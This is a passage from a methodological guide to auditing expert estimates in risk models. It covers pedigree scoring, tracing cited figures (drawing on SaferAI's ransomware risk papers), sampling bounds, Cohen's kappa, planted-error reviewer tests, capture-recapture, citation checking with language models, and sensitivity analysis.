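| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guess or rule of thumb | Preliminary, reliability unknown | Weak and indirect |
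| 0 | No clear relation | Crude speculation | No discernible rigour | None |

The first two columns largely overlap with the three labels. An exact measure from a large sample is research, a well-correlated proxy needs an extrapolation, and an educated guess is an assumption. The other two columns add information that the labels omit. The survey of 800 attempts would simply be labelled research, but it might score 4 for proxy, 4 for empirical basis and 3 for method, and 0 for validation if nobody has compared its result with anything else.

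The proxy column also shows how closely the source data matches what is being estimated. A survey of banks is a closer proxy for the success rate at insurance companies than for the rate at farms, but both estimates get the same label. A pedigree score would distinguish them. It would also show when a close extrapolation from excellent data deserves more trust than a poor direct measurement. A reader who treats the three labels as a ranking will miss this and always prefer the direct measurement.

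Much of this advantage disappears if analysts average the scores. A number that scores 4, 4, 0 and 0 has the same average as one that scores 2 on everything. But the first came from a large sample of the right quantity, collected by a method with no discernible rigour and never checked, while the second is mediocre on all four criteria. The two numbers need quite different improvements, so it is better to print all four scores.

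### The IPCC's terms for evidence and agreement

Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. Mastrandrea and colleagues ask them to justify the ratings in a "traceable account" in the chapter text. Authors can combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high, and can express a quantified probability on a separate scale. The IPCC kept this framework for its sixth assessment.

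An auditor of expert estimates can't copy the IPCC's evidence scale unchanged, because it counts expert judgement as a kind of evidence. That is reasonable for a panel weighing everything known about the climate, but in an audit it would be circular, since each expert's guess would count as evidence for itself.

The rating for agreement shows how much the experts' estimates differ, which the three labels don't. If five experts guess the number of attackers, the label is assumption whether they all say about 50 or their guesses run from 5 to 5,000. Readers should know which it is, especially if the guesses vary that widely. But agreement is weak support for a number when the experts have no data. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they suggest that authors write down their individual assessments before any discussion.

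They also match the precision of a statement to what is known. For a poorly understood variable, authors should only explain what governs it. With more knowledge, they can give its direction, then an order of magnitude, a range, a probability and finally a full distribution. By this standard, an IPCC author might write "tens of attackers, possibly hundreds" and give no exact figure. A modeller can't multiply "tens" by 20, so they have to choose a number more precise than the evidence allows. Labelling that number an assumption warns the reader of this.

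The IPCC tells its authors not to describe an outcome as "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33% to 66%, just because they don't know how likely it is. This rule would be useful in any audit. An expert who gives a probability of 50% may have good evidence that the chances are even or may have no idea, so the auditor should check the rationale to find out which.

### What finer scores cost

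Scoring estimates with the pedigree matrix takes more time than labelling them. The health study in which experts estimated 18 quantities would need 36 labels, one for each best guess and one for each range. With the matrix, it would need 72 scores for the best guesses alone, and 144 if the ranges were scored separately. Each score would also need a reason so that readers could tell where it came from.

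Assigning pedigree scores also takes judgment. PBL points to a 2001 method by Risbey and colleagues for drafting the scores through expert elicitation. This may be the only practical option in a specialized field, but it uses experts' opinions of the evidence to assess experts' estimates. A score of 3 rather than 2 for method can easily depend on which experts took part. It is much easier to establish whether a survey covered banks or insurance companies.

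Scoring each input in several ways also burdens readers. O'Reilly's *Uncertainty* notes that the IPCC designed its terms to make reports clearer, but that the stylized language makes them harder to read. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on the IPCC's reports, says that adding a confidence scale to the scales for evidence and agreement sometimes causes confusion. If climate scientists with an official guidance note have this trouble, a busy official reading a model of hacking losses is unlikely to absorb four scores per input.

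It is probably best to label every estimate and save the pedigree scores for a few influential inputs. Even then, scoring the number of attackers would reveal little, because it would score close to zero on every criterion, as anyone who had read "assumption" would expect. Scores would be more informative for the 20 attempts a year, because the auditor would have to ask how closely attacks on hospitals resemble attacks on this industry, and how many groups' records the police seized.

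## Tracing an estimate back to its source

A basis label is provisional until the auditor has opened the source. The 5% success rate in the loss model counts as research only if the industry survey exists, reports 40 successes in 800 attempts, and uses the model's definition of an attempt. The auditor checks this by following the number back through every document that repeated it to the people who first measured it. Declared assumptions need no tracing because nobody claims a source for them.

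### Five checks and the faults they find

| Check | Typical fault | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Find the original source | The citation leads to someone who repeated the number | The page credits another organisation, or is a list of statistics |
| Confirm that it contains the number | The number isn't there | A search finds nothing, or finds the same digits attached to something else |
| Compare quantity, population, period and definition | The source measured something different | The nouns and verbs around the number change from one document to the next |
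| Repeat the arithmetic | A slip, or an input that changes partway through | The result differs, or one quantity has two values |
| Look for shared sources | One study counts as several | Two sources give the same unusual figure |

Several real examples come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the French organisation SaferAI. The paper includes the sources and reasoning behind one set of baseline estimates, so outsiders can trace them. The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

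Some citations are to lists, such as a web page called "36 Ransomware Attack Statistics 2023". (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Wikipedia is the cited source for the figures that criminals using one brand of ransomware, LockBit, made about 1,700 attacks in the United States and collected $91 million. Wikipedia's editors didn't count the attacks, so an auditor has to follow their reference, and then that page's reference if necessary. It helps to copy out the sentence containing the number from each source, because the wording often changes while the number stays the same. A number is unsupported if the trail ends at a page with no source, even if many sites repeat it.

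Next, the auditor looks for the number itself, including in charts and in phrases like "just under half". Sometimes a copying error is visible before the auditor opens the source. For firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, Murray and colleagues give an average ransom demand of $109,000 and an average payment of $330,000, both from a survey by the security company Sophos. Victims rarely pay three times what the criminals ask, so the two figures were probably swapped. The averages may instead cover different groups of firms, and the auditor would need to check the survey to find out.

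Comparing definitions takes more judgement. One list gives 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, while another source gives about 2,500 ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025. Murray and colleagues divided the 493 million by an assumed 3,000 criminals and got about 160,000 attempts per criminal per year. They concluded that such statistics may count every phishing email or automated scan, so they worked from successful attacks instead. This check takes a minute and is worth trying on any total that looks too large.

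Repeating the arithmetic can expose a hidden definition even when the answer is right. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on method, cites an American aviation rule that allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. It converts this to one every 114,155 aircraft years. The division is correct, but it uses all 8,760 hours in a year, so it defines an aircraft year as a year of continuous flight. An aircraft that flew 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours. None of the paper's estimates depends on this figure, but the same slip in a model's input could treble an estimated risk.

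The cyber paper also contains an example of a shared source. To show that ransomware gangs favour medium-sized firms, Murray and colleagues cite the security firm Coveware, which found that the average victim had 231 employees, down 32% from the previous quarter. They also cite a news article that gives the same two figures. Two separate surveys are unlikely to agree so exactly, so the article almost certainly repeats Coveware's figures.

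Expert panels can have this fault on a larger scale. Five experts may cite five articles that all lead back to one survey, and their agreement then says little more than the survey does. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *n* equally good experts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Five experts whose estimates have a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent experts. An auditor can rarely measure the correlation, but can list the original sources and mark which experts relied on each. Some overlap is unavoidable when everyone reads the same dossier, but it becomes a fault when the analyst presents the experts' agreement as independent confirmation.

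### A headline about ransomware

The methodology paper's references include Cybersecurity Asia's *Barracuda Report*, an August 2024 article with the headline that 44% of ransomware attacks were "stopped during lateral movement". Lateral movement is the stage at which intruders spread from the first computer they entered to others on the same network. A modeller could easily turn this headline into an input by reasoning that if defenders stop 44% of attacks at this stage, 56% get through.

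The article reprints most of *Threat Spotlight* (2024), a post by Barracuda, the security firm that collected the data. Other outlets reported the same finding, including CRN India in *44% of foiled ransomware attacks are caught during lateral movement* and Help Net Security in *Lateral movement* (2024). All four pieces include the 44% figure but describe it differently.

| Publisher | What happened to the 44% | What it is 44% of |
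|---|---|---|
| Barracuda, original post | "Spotted by the lateral movement detection engine" | "The ransomware attacks" |
| Cybersecurity Asia, headline | "Stopped" | Ransomware attacks |
| CRN India, headline | "Caught" | "Foiled" ransomware attacks |
| Help Net Security | "Spotted" | "Unfolding" ransomware attacks |

Barracuda's figure doesn't support the headline's word "stopped". It shows which of the company's detection systems noticed the attack, and an alarm can come too late. The text of the Cybersecurity Asia article keeps Barracuda's "spotted", so whoever wrote the headline made the change. Barracuda also describes two attacks in detail, and in both the intruders spread through the network and encrypted some files before the defences contained them. Barracuda doesn't say which system noticed those two, but a similar attack could be among the 44%.

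The denominator is also easy to mistake. The post draws on a sample of 200 publicised incidents in 37 countries, from August 2023 to July 2024, and on detections among Barracuda's own customers in the first half of 2024. The 44% comes from the customer detections. Help Net Security mentions the 200 incidents shortly after the 44% without separating the two datasets, so a reader could reasonably conclude that defenders spotted 88 of the 200.

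Even the original post doesn't give the number of attacks that the 44% is a share of. Barracuda counted 6,052 "instances" that indicated a likely attack, but an instance is a tool, technique or behaviour, and a single attack can involve several. The total also can't include attacks that none of the firm's systems noticed. If the engine spotted 44 out of 100 detected attacks and another 100 went unnoticed, its share of all attacks would be 22%. CRN India's word "foiled" at least suggests that successful attacks may be missing.

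Barracuda's later figures show how much the denominator matters. Its *The Managed XDR Global Threat Report* found that 96% of 2025 incidents involving lateral movement ended with the release of ransomware. The earlier 44% is a share of detected attacks, classified by what detected them, while the 96% is a share of incidents that had reached lateral movement, classified by how they ended. A modeller estimating the chance of getting past this stage could take either 56% (the remainder after the 44%) or 96% from the same company, and would need to know far more about which incidents it counted before trusting either.

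An estimate that relied on 44% of attacks being stopped would therefore be unsupported. Murray and colleagues make no such estimate in the methodology paper, where the 44% appears only in the title of the cited article.

### The number they cited the article for

Murray and colleagues cite the article for the claim that 6% of Barracuda's security alerts in the first quarter of 2025 were for suspicious scripts. But the article is from August 2024, so it can't contain data from 2025. The only 6% in its text is the share of the 200 publicised incidents that hit financial services. Most likely, somebody found the figure in a later Barracuda report and attached the wrong reference. An auditor should record the 6% as unsupported until the team finds the right reference.

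Correcting the reference would probably not change the model. The 6% is part of the team's rationale for giving the attackers a 50% chance of success at one step, with a range of 20% to 90%. No calculation leads from 6% to 50%. In a test with planted errors, the team used the same 6% to support a false estimate of 85%, so the 6% can't have determined either estimate. The 50% is much closer to an assumption than its citations suggest, and the team partly admits this at the end of the rationale, where it warns that the "source material is weak".

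A citation that had no effect on the estimate is easy to miss because the source may be genuine. The auditor should ask what the estimate would have been without that source. If the estimate would have been the same, the citation is background reading, and the auditor shouldn't classify the estimate as better supported because of it.

### An estimate built from several sources

Tracing takes longer when an estimate combines several figures. In the cyber paper, Murray and colleagues estimate that, without AI, about 10 criminal groups (range 1 to 40) carry out one kind of ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms. To get this figure, the researchers start with all "affiliates", the criminals who use ransomware supplied by a larger gang, and narrow them down.

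| Groups left | Calculation | Stated basis | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 affiliates | 3 × 150 + 5 × 50 | LockBit had 193 affiliates. The 150 and 50 are assumptions. | The team estimates that about 80 gangs exist but counts the affiliates of eight. |
| 200 groups of about ten people | 700 ÷ 3 | Assumption | The exact answer is 233. |
| 80 that attack firms of the right size | 200 × 40% | Assumption, after several reports on victims | The closest figure in those reports is 39% of attacked companies. |
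| 32 that both lock and steal data | 80 × 40% | A list of statistics, which gives 40.9% | The list gives a share of attacks and isn't the original source. |
| 10 that get in through a software flaw | 32 × 29% | Sophos survey | The 29% is also a share of attacks. |

The last three percentages describe attacks or victims, but the calculation needs percentages of groups. The two match only if every group makes the same number of attacks and never switches methods. If groups do switch, more than 29% of them will use software flaws at least some of the time. The team doesn't explain this step, so strictly the percentages are unsupported as shares of groups. The team could fix this by stating the assumption.

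The Sophos figure also depends on how one describes the victims. It is 29% for firms with 100 to 250 employees but 25% for firms with revenue of $10 million to $50 million, and the model's firms roughly fit both descriptions. Using 25% would leave 8 groups. The team was also inconsistent, using 32% for this share instead of 29% at both ends of the range without giving a reason. With 29%, the top of the range would be about 36 groups rather than 40, and the bottom would still be 1.

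These faults are real but small. The assumption that a third of affiliates are organised groups matters much more. The team used 10% and 50% for the ends of its range, and putting those values into the main calculation gives about 3 and 16 groups, respectively. An auditor should report the size of each fault's effect, because reporting only "three faults found" would mislead readers about where the uncertainty lies.

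Murray and colleagues use LockBit's number of affiliates again to estimate how many attacks each group makes. They divide LockBit's 2,500 victims over four years by 190 affiliates and get about three a year each. If LockBit had twice as many affiliates, there would be more groups in the model but fewer successful attacks per group, so the two errors would partly cancel when the model multiplies the two estimates. An auditor can tell whether errors from a shared source will cancel or add up only by checking how the model uses each number.

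### How US agencies keep numbers traceable

Few earthquakes strong enough to threaten a nuclear plant have occurred near any given site, so safety studies depend on experts' interpretations of sparse data. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a process named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidance in 1997 after two large studies gave very different results for the same sites. In this process, a team first evaluates the data and models that other specialists have produced, then builds its own model.

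A 2012 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States followed this process. Its data summary tables list the material the team considered, and its data evaluation tables rate the quality of each item and how much the team relied on it. Similar tables would have helped with the 6% in the methodology paper, because somebody would have had to record that the team hardly relied on that figure.

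The larger SSHAC studies also have a participatory peer review panel. Its members attend the workshops and comment on both the technical case and the process while the work is under way. They can point out a missing or misread source before other numbers depend on it. But reviewers who have advised a team for years may find it hard to criticise the result.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says in its *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) that documentation should let an analyst who doesn't know the programme recreate the estimate. The GAO also prefers primary data to secondary data. Recreating an estimate takes longer than reading about it but exposes gaps much better. For example, anyone who tried to recreate the range of 1 to 40 groups would immediately have to choose between 29% and 32%.

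The Department of Energy's project to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada shows the risk of letting tracing fall behind. Staff could mark an unconfirmed input "to be verified" and carry on working, which is a sensible way to avoid delays if somebody later confirms or replaces the number. But audits in the late 1990s found data that the project couldn't properly trace to their sources, and in 2004 the GAO reported that problems with data, models and software were still recurring.

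In 2005, the department disclosed emails suggesting that government scientists had made up some of the quality records for their work on how water seeps into the mountain. The department later reviewed their estimates and found them consistent with other research, but had the work redone anyway. Even a roughly correct estimate can be very hard to defend before a regulator if nobody trusts the records behind it.

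### Sampling when there are too many numbers to trace

Tracing every number in a large model may be impractical. A sensible compromise is to trace all the numbers that strongly affect the result and a random sample of the rest. Auditors can then use the sample to estimate an upper limit on how many of the rest are faulty.

If a share *p* of the numbers is faulty, the chance that *n* random traces find no fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 10% faulty and 30 traces, the chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a clean result would be surprising. The 95% upper limit is the fault rate at which the chance of a clean result falls to 5%:

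(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

Even if thirty traces turn up no faults, almost one number in ten could still be wrong. When a sample has no faults, dividing 3 by the number of traces gives roughly this upper limit on the share of wrong numbers. The table shows how many traces a lower limit would require.

| Random traces | Faults found | 95% upper limit on the fault rate |
|---|---|---|
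| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 59 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 0 | 1.0% |

These limits are slightly too pessimistic for a small model, because the auditor knows that the traced numbers are sound. If 30 random traces from a pool of 100 numbers find no fault, the auditor can say with the same confidence that at most eight of the 100 are faulty.

All of this holds only if the sample is random. Somebody other than the modeller should number all the sourced inputs and draw from the list by computer. A number whose source can't be found counts as a fault, and the auditor mustn't swap it for one that is easier to trace. Checking 30 numbers drawn from the whole list takes longer than checking ten from each of three reports, but it reveals much more because faults tend to cluster. A person who misreads a report once may misread it throughout.

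The team should decide beforehand what counts as a fault. Using 32% in place of 29% would count under a strict rule, but not under one that ignores changes of less than, say, a fifth. If the auditor finds a serious fault in the sample, they should trace the other numbers from the same source and then enlarge the random sample.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every fault in the numbers traced. If the auditor notices only four faults in five, the limit after 30 clean traces rises from 9.5% to about 12%. Software that checks citations could make larger samples practical, but the calculation would have to include the software's error rate.

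## Checking the auditors

Auditors misread sources and overlook faults, so a team needs to estimate how often this happens. After choosing an auditor, it can have two people label the same numbers, plant errors to see whether a reviewer notices them, or compare the faults found by two separate audits.

### Who should do the audit

The analyst who built the model is the cheapest auditor and knows where every file is. But an analyst who mistook "attempts" for "successful attempts" while building the model will probably make the same mistake while checking it. *Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, gives an extreme example. The tool that built a piece of work caught almost none of its false citations and arithmetic slips, while a separate auditing tool caught nearly all of them. This is one practitioner's example involving software, so it is weak evidence about people.

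Another member of the expert panel understands the subject and has read the dossier, but is unlikely to notice if the dossier left out an important study. Panel members also have their own estimates to defend, and may be lenient with a colleague who will audit them next.

An outside specialist is the best person to notice that a number can't be right, or that attacks on hospitals don't resemble attacks on this industry. But specialists are busy and may judge a number by whether it fits what they already know instead of checking the survey it came from, so a false but plausible number can get past them. In a small field, the specialist may even have written the cited study.

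A paid reviewer with no special knowledge will redo the division on page 31, but may not realise that a survey of phishing emails can't supply a success rate for whole campaigns. A reviewer who hopes for another contract also has a reason not to embarrass the client, and one who earns a fee per fault will report every rounding error. A flat fee helps, as does a rule that the findings go into the file unedited.

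For most models, a paid reviewer should probably trace the numbers and a specialist should judge the extrapolations. The analyst should answer their questions but not assign labels. The team can also withhold the model's final result from the auditors until the audit is over, because auditors who like the result may look less closely at the numbers behind it.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

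Suppose two auditors separately label the same 40 numbers, with these invented results.

| | Auditor 2: research | Auditor 2: extrapolation | Auditor 2: assumption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1: research | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Auditor 1: extrapolation | 3 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| Auditor 1: assumption | 0 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Total | 12 | 16 | 12 | 40 |

They agree on 9 + 12 + 9 = 30 numbers, or 75%. Some of this agreement could be luck. If both had handed out labels at random, but in the same proportions as in the table, they would both have chosen "research" for 10/40 × 12/40 = 7.5% of the numbers. Adding the other two labels gives

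chance agreement = (10 × 12 + 18 × 16 + 12 × 12) ÷ 40² = 0.345

Cohen's kappa measures how far the auditors got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.75 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345) ≈ 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On the scale used in *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, 0.62 is "substantial" agreement, although the paper calls the scale's categories arbitrary. On the stricter scale in *A Test of Reliability*, it is only "moderate". Because the label depends on the scale, it is better to publish the whole table than to report only a label. The sample of forty numbers is also small, so the 95% range for this kappa is wide, from roughly 0.4 to 0.8.

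Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which is one reason *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against comparing it across studies. In a model where nearly everything is a guess, two auditors might each label 36 of the 40 numbers as assumptions and four as research, and agree on 36 numbers overall. Their agreement is 90%, but chance alone would produce 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. These auditors agree more often than the two in the table, but their kappa is lower.

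Kappa tests whether the definitions are clear enough for two people to apply them in the same way. A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right, because two auditors who both trust a headline without opening the original report will agree perfectly.

### Settling the ten disagreements

In the table, neither auditor chose "research" for a number that the other called an assumption. In four of the disagreements, one auditor chose research and the other extrapolation, probably because they disagreed about whether a difference between the source and the question needed an adjustment. In the other six, one chose extrapolation and the other assumption, probably because they disagreed about whether the expert's reasoning was good enough to count as an inference.

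Each auditor should write down a reason for the label before they talk, so that the more confident one doesn't simply win. Sometimes they disagree because one of them has missed a page, and opening the source settles it. If they have read the same page but differ over the rule, such as whether a survey from two years ago needs adjusting, they should agree on a rule and apply it to all 40 numbers. That includes the 30 whose labels already matched, because the auditors may have chosen the same label for different reasons.

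A fixed order of checks can prevent some disputes. *BibAgent* (2026), which describes software for finding faulty citations, sorts them into five types. If a citation has several faults, annotators record only the first one they reach in this order:

1. A reader can't find the source.
2. The source isn't fit to serve as evidence, for example because the journal has retracted it.
3. The source doesn't contain what the citation claims.
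4. The claim stretches a sound result to another population or setting.
5. The claim overstates how strong the evidence is.

An auditor of expert estimates could use much the same order. At the fourth step, though, the auditor would check whether the expert had explained any declared extrapolation, rather than treat it as a fault.

If two auditors still disagree after discussion, a third person can decide, or the file can show both labels. Where the team needs a single label, the weaker one is safer. The team should publish the kappa from before the discussion, because afterward it will be close to 1 even if the definitions were unclear.

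### SaferAI's test with planted errors

A team can measure how many errors its auditors catch by planting some and counting how many they find. Agreement between auditors doesn't show this. Murray and colleagues ran such a test on one of the cybersecurity experts who reviewed their baseline estimates. They took a ransomware scenario containing twelve probabilities, replaced three with false values and rewrote the rationales to match. They told him only that the scenario might contain deliberately false values.

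| Step in the attack | Team's real estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code on the victim's computers | 50% (20% to 90%) | 85% (60% to 95%) | Probably "a little high"; perhaps 60% (40% to 80%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25% to 90%) | 90% (50% to 98%) | Also "a little high" |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% (75% to 95%) | 25% (10% to 40%) | Not a significant obstacle, since someone would have to check the logs, and about 60% of the files is often enough |

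He challenged all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that their process works as planned, at least for cyber risk. Two of the challenges are convincing. His 60% for running malicious code is much closer to the real 50% than to the false 85%, and for collecting files he rejected the false argument as well as the number. The third is doubtful because he gave no figure. The team thinks his comment on administrator rights puts him closer to the real estimate, but if by "a little high" he meant that 85% would be about right, he was closer to the false one.

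Knowing how he reacted to the nine genuine estimates would help a great deal in judging the result. According to the paper, an appendix contains the full logs, but it covers only the three falsified steps. Accepting all nine genuine estimates would mean he was very good at telling true from false, but the test shows little if he also called most of them a little high. Someone who challenged nine of the twelve estimates at random would catch all three false ones 38% of the time.

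Even a perfect score on three errors leaves a wide range of possible detection rates. A reviewer who catches a share *p* of errors has a chance of *p*³ of catching all three. Setting this to 5%, as with the random traces, gives the 95% lower limit:

*p*³ = 0.05

*p* ≈ 0.37

So the reviewer's true detection rate could be as low as 37%. To show with the same confidence that it is at least 90%, he would have to catch 29 planted errors out of 29. The warning may also have made him more suspicious than he would be in an ordinary review.

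The planted errors were also large. They moved the estimates by 35, 20 and 65 percentage points, and the smallest drew the mildest comment. A reviewer who relies on experience would have little chance of noticing that a team had used 32% where its source had 29%.

The test also measured whether an expert finds a number implausible, not whether he checks the evidence for it. The false rationale for running malicious code repeated the wrongly referenced figure of 6% of security alerts, and the reviewer's published comment doesn't mention the reference. He may not have thought it was his job to open the sources, but an evidence auditor would have to open them.

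A better test would include errors of different sizes and kinds, such as a wrong page number, a changed denominator or a citation to a real study that doesn't contain the figure. It would leave most numbers alone and record the auditor's reaction to every number. Somebody outside the audit should keep the list of planted errors and restore the true values before anyone runs the model. Few teams could plant 29 errors in one file, but a team could spread them over several audits.

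### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Two independent audits can also give a rough idea of how many faults both of them missed. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. Suppose Auditor 1 finds 12 faults and Auditor 2 finds 10, and six faults are on both lists. Auditor 2 has found six of Auditor 1's 12 faults, which suggests that she finds about half of all faults. Her 10 faults are then about half of the total:

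total faults = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about four remain unseen.

The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With five faults in common, it would be 24 faults, seven of them unseen, and with seven in common it would be 17, two of them unseen. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014), a case study from software development, reports that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. Few teams checking a risk model could assign that many, so they should treat "four unseen" as a rough warning.

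The calculation assumes that the audits are independent, meaning that a fault Auditor 1 finds is no more likely than any other to be found by Auditor 2. This assumption fails if the auditors confer, and it can fail even if they don't, because some faults are easier to see than others. Suppose there are 10 obvious faults and 20 subtle ones, and each auditor finds 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones. Each would find about 11 faults, with about eight in common, and the formula would give a total of about 15. Together they would have found about 14, so they would think they had found nearly all the faults when they had missed more than half.

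The formula instead gives too high a total when the auditors have different strengths. If one mostly checks arithmetic and the other mostly compares definitions, they find few of the same faults. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for faults that vary in difficulty or reviewers who vary in skill.

The team should first throw out false alarms, because they will rarely be on both lists and will inflate the total. The faults that only one auditor found are also worth reading. If all four that Auditor 1 missed involve definitions, the team knows what to look for in another pass.

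### Language models as citation checkers

Language models can do part of the tracing. The auditor gives the model a claim and the cited source, and asks whether the source supports the claim. This is a narrower task than supplying the estimate in place of an expert.

Models do well when given the relevant passage. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), a model's verdicts matched the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, this was higher than the doctors' agreement with each other. Wu, Wu and colleagues later published the work in a journal as *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a small model classified citation failures in five ways, and its agreement with the majority view of three people had a kappa of 0.79 to 0.88.

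*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared a model with two people on 70 medical claims, each paired with a word-for-word quotation. Agreement (kappa) was 0.86 and 0.81 between the model and each person, and 0.85 between the two people. The model disagreed with one person six times and with the other eight times, and it was stricter in all 14 cases.

Ordinary citations are much harder to check. In *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several 2025 models on two collections. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of items a model puts in a category that belong there with the share of that category's items it finds. The best model without extra training averaged about 85% on short scientific claims that people had already isolated and compared with abstracts. On 222 real citations from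 leading journals, no such model scored above 25% at identifying the faulty ones.

The second test was harsh, because it counted minor inaccuracies as faults, and in most runs the models saw only the abstract or a few extracts. But when Huang and colleagues gave one model the full text of each paper, its score on faulty citations fell from about 19% to 11%.

Some of the reported mistakes would matter in an audit of numbers. One model accepted the claim that Nigerians were the largest group of doctors in the United States trained in sub-Saharan Africa, although the source reported only that their number had grown the most. Another error arose when a citation and its source gave the same quantity in different units.

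In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) altered about 60% of the sourced claims in a report on 25 topics. Eight models judged 624 pairs of claim and source. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest alterations and almost all of the crudest, but they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Their agreement with human-reviewed labels on factual support ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, and price didn't predict accuracy. These results come from a single document, so other material could give different rates.

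These error rates show how much work a model might save. Suppose a model checks 200 citations, of which 50 are faulty, roughly the share among the 250 journal citations from which Huang and colleagues took their 222. If the model catches 90% of the faults and wrongly rejects 18% of the sound citations, it flags 45 + 27 = 72 citations for a person to open. The other 128 still include five faults. If it wrongly rejects 47% of the sound citations, the person has to open about 116. The model saves between two-fifths and two-thirds of the reading, but the team can't assume that the citations it passes are sound, so a person should trace a random sample of those as well.

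Many sources in a risk model are behind a paywall or in a company's files. The software in *BibAgent* infers a paywalled paper's probable contents from later papers that cite it. This is risky in an audit, which is meant to avoid relying on people who repeat a claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy on 6,350 artificial citation errors was nearly perfect with accessible sources but only 66% to 80% with paywalled ones. If nobody has the document, the model's output is at most a reason to get it.

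Using two models as auditors doesn't make their checks independent. Leung and colleagues found that one pair of models from different companies gave the same answer 93.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. Neither model had a kappa above 0.62 against the human-reviewed labels on either question they judged, so the two probably share many mistakes. Using the overlap between the faults they find to estimate how many they both miss would therefore give too low a figure.

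Before using a model, a team should test it on about 50 of its own citations that a person has already checked, and record both kinds of error. The team should also have the model quote the passage behind each verdict. An auditor can check in seconds whether the quotation is in the source before judging whether it supports the number.

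## Deciding which unsupported estimates matter and what to do with them

An audit can easily produce a long list of unsupported estimates and declared assumptions, most of which hardly affect the model's result. To choose which to work on, the auditor has to consider both each number's label and how much the number affects the result.

### Measuring each input's influence

Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's result changes when its inputs change. In the simplest version, the analyst moves one input from the bottom to the top of its range and keeps the others at their best guesses. The table shows how this changes the $10 million yearly loss in the invented hacking model.

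| Input | Label of best guess | Loss at bottom of range | Loss at top of range | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Assumption | $2 million | $50 million | 68% |
| Attempts per attacker | Extrapolation | $5 million | $20 million | 13% |
| Share that succeed | Research | $6 million | $16 million | 6% |
| Loss per successful attempt | Research | $5 million | $20 million | 13% |

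Analysts often draw these results as a tornado diagram, a stack of horizontal bars with the longest at the top. The National Academies' *Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of advice to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recommends using these diagrams to choose which inputs to examine more closely.

The last column comes from a short calculation. Taking logarithms turns the model's multiplication into addition:

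ln(yearly loss) = ln(attackers) + ln(attempts) + ln(success rate) + ln(loss per attempt)

Variance is a standard measure of spread, and the variances of independent quantities add up. Suppose that the four inputs are independent, that each is lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), and that every range covers the same probability, say 80%. Each input's variance is then proportional to the square of ln(top ÷ bottom), so the attackers' share is

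(ln 25)² ÷ [(ln 25)² + (ln 4)² + (ln 2.67)² + (ln 4)²] = 10.36 ÷ 15.17 ≈ 68%

On the same assumptions, the 80% range for the yearly loss is about $1.4 million to $69 million. If the industry learned the exact success rate and it was 5%, the range would still be $1.5 million to $66 million. If it learned that there were exactly 50 attackers, the range would shrink to $3.3 million to $29 million.

Three of the four best guesses have a source, but calling the model "75% supported" would mislead readers because the fourth accounts for more of the uncertainty than the other three together. An analyst could also easily inflate the percentage without learning anything new, by splitting the loss per attempt into ransom, repairs and lost sales, all taken from the same regulator's reports. Five of the six inputs would then have sources.

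The 68% also needs some caution because it depends on the expert's decision to divide and multiply 50 by five. If the expert had halved and doubled it instead, the attackers' share would be 29%, the same as for attempts and for loss per attempt. An auditor should therefore try several widths for any range that is itself an assumption and check whether the same input still has the largest share.

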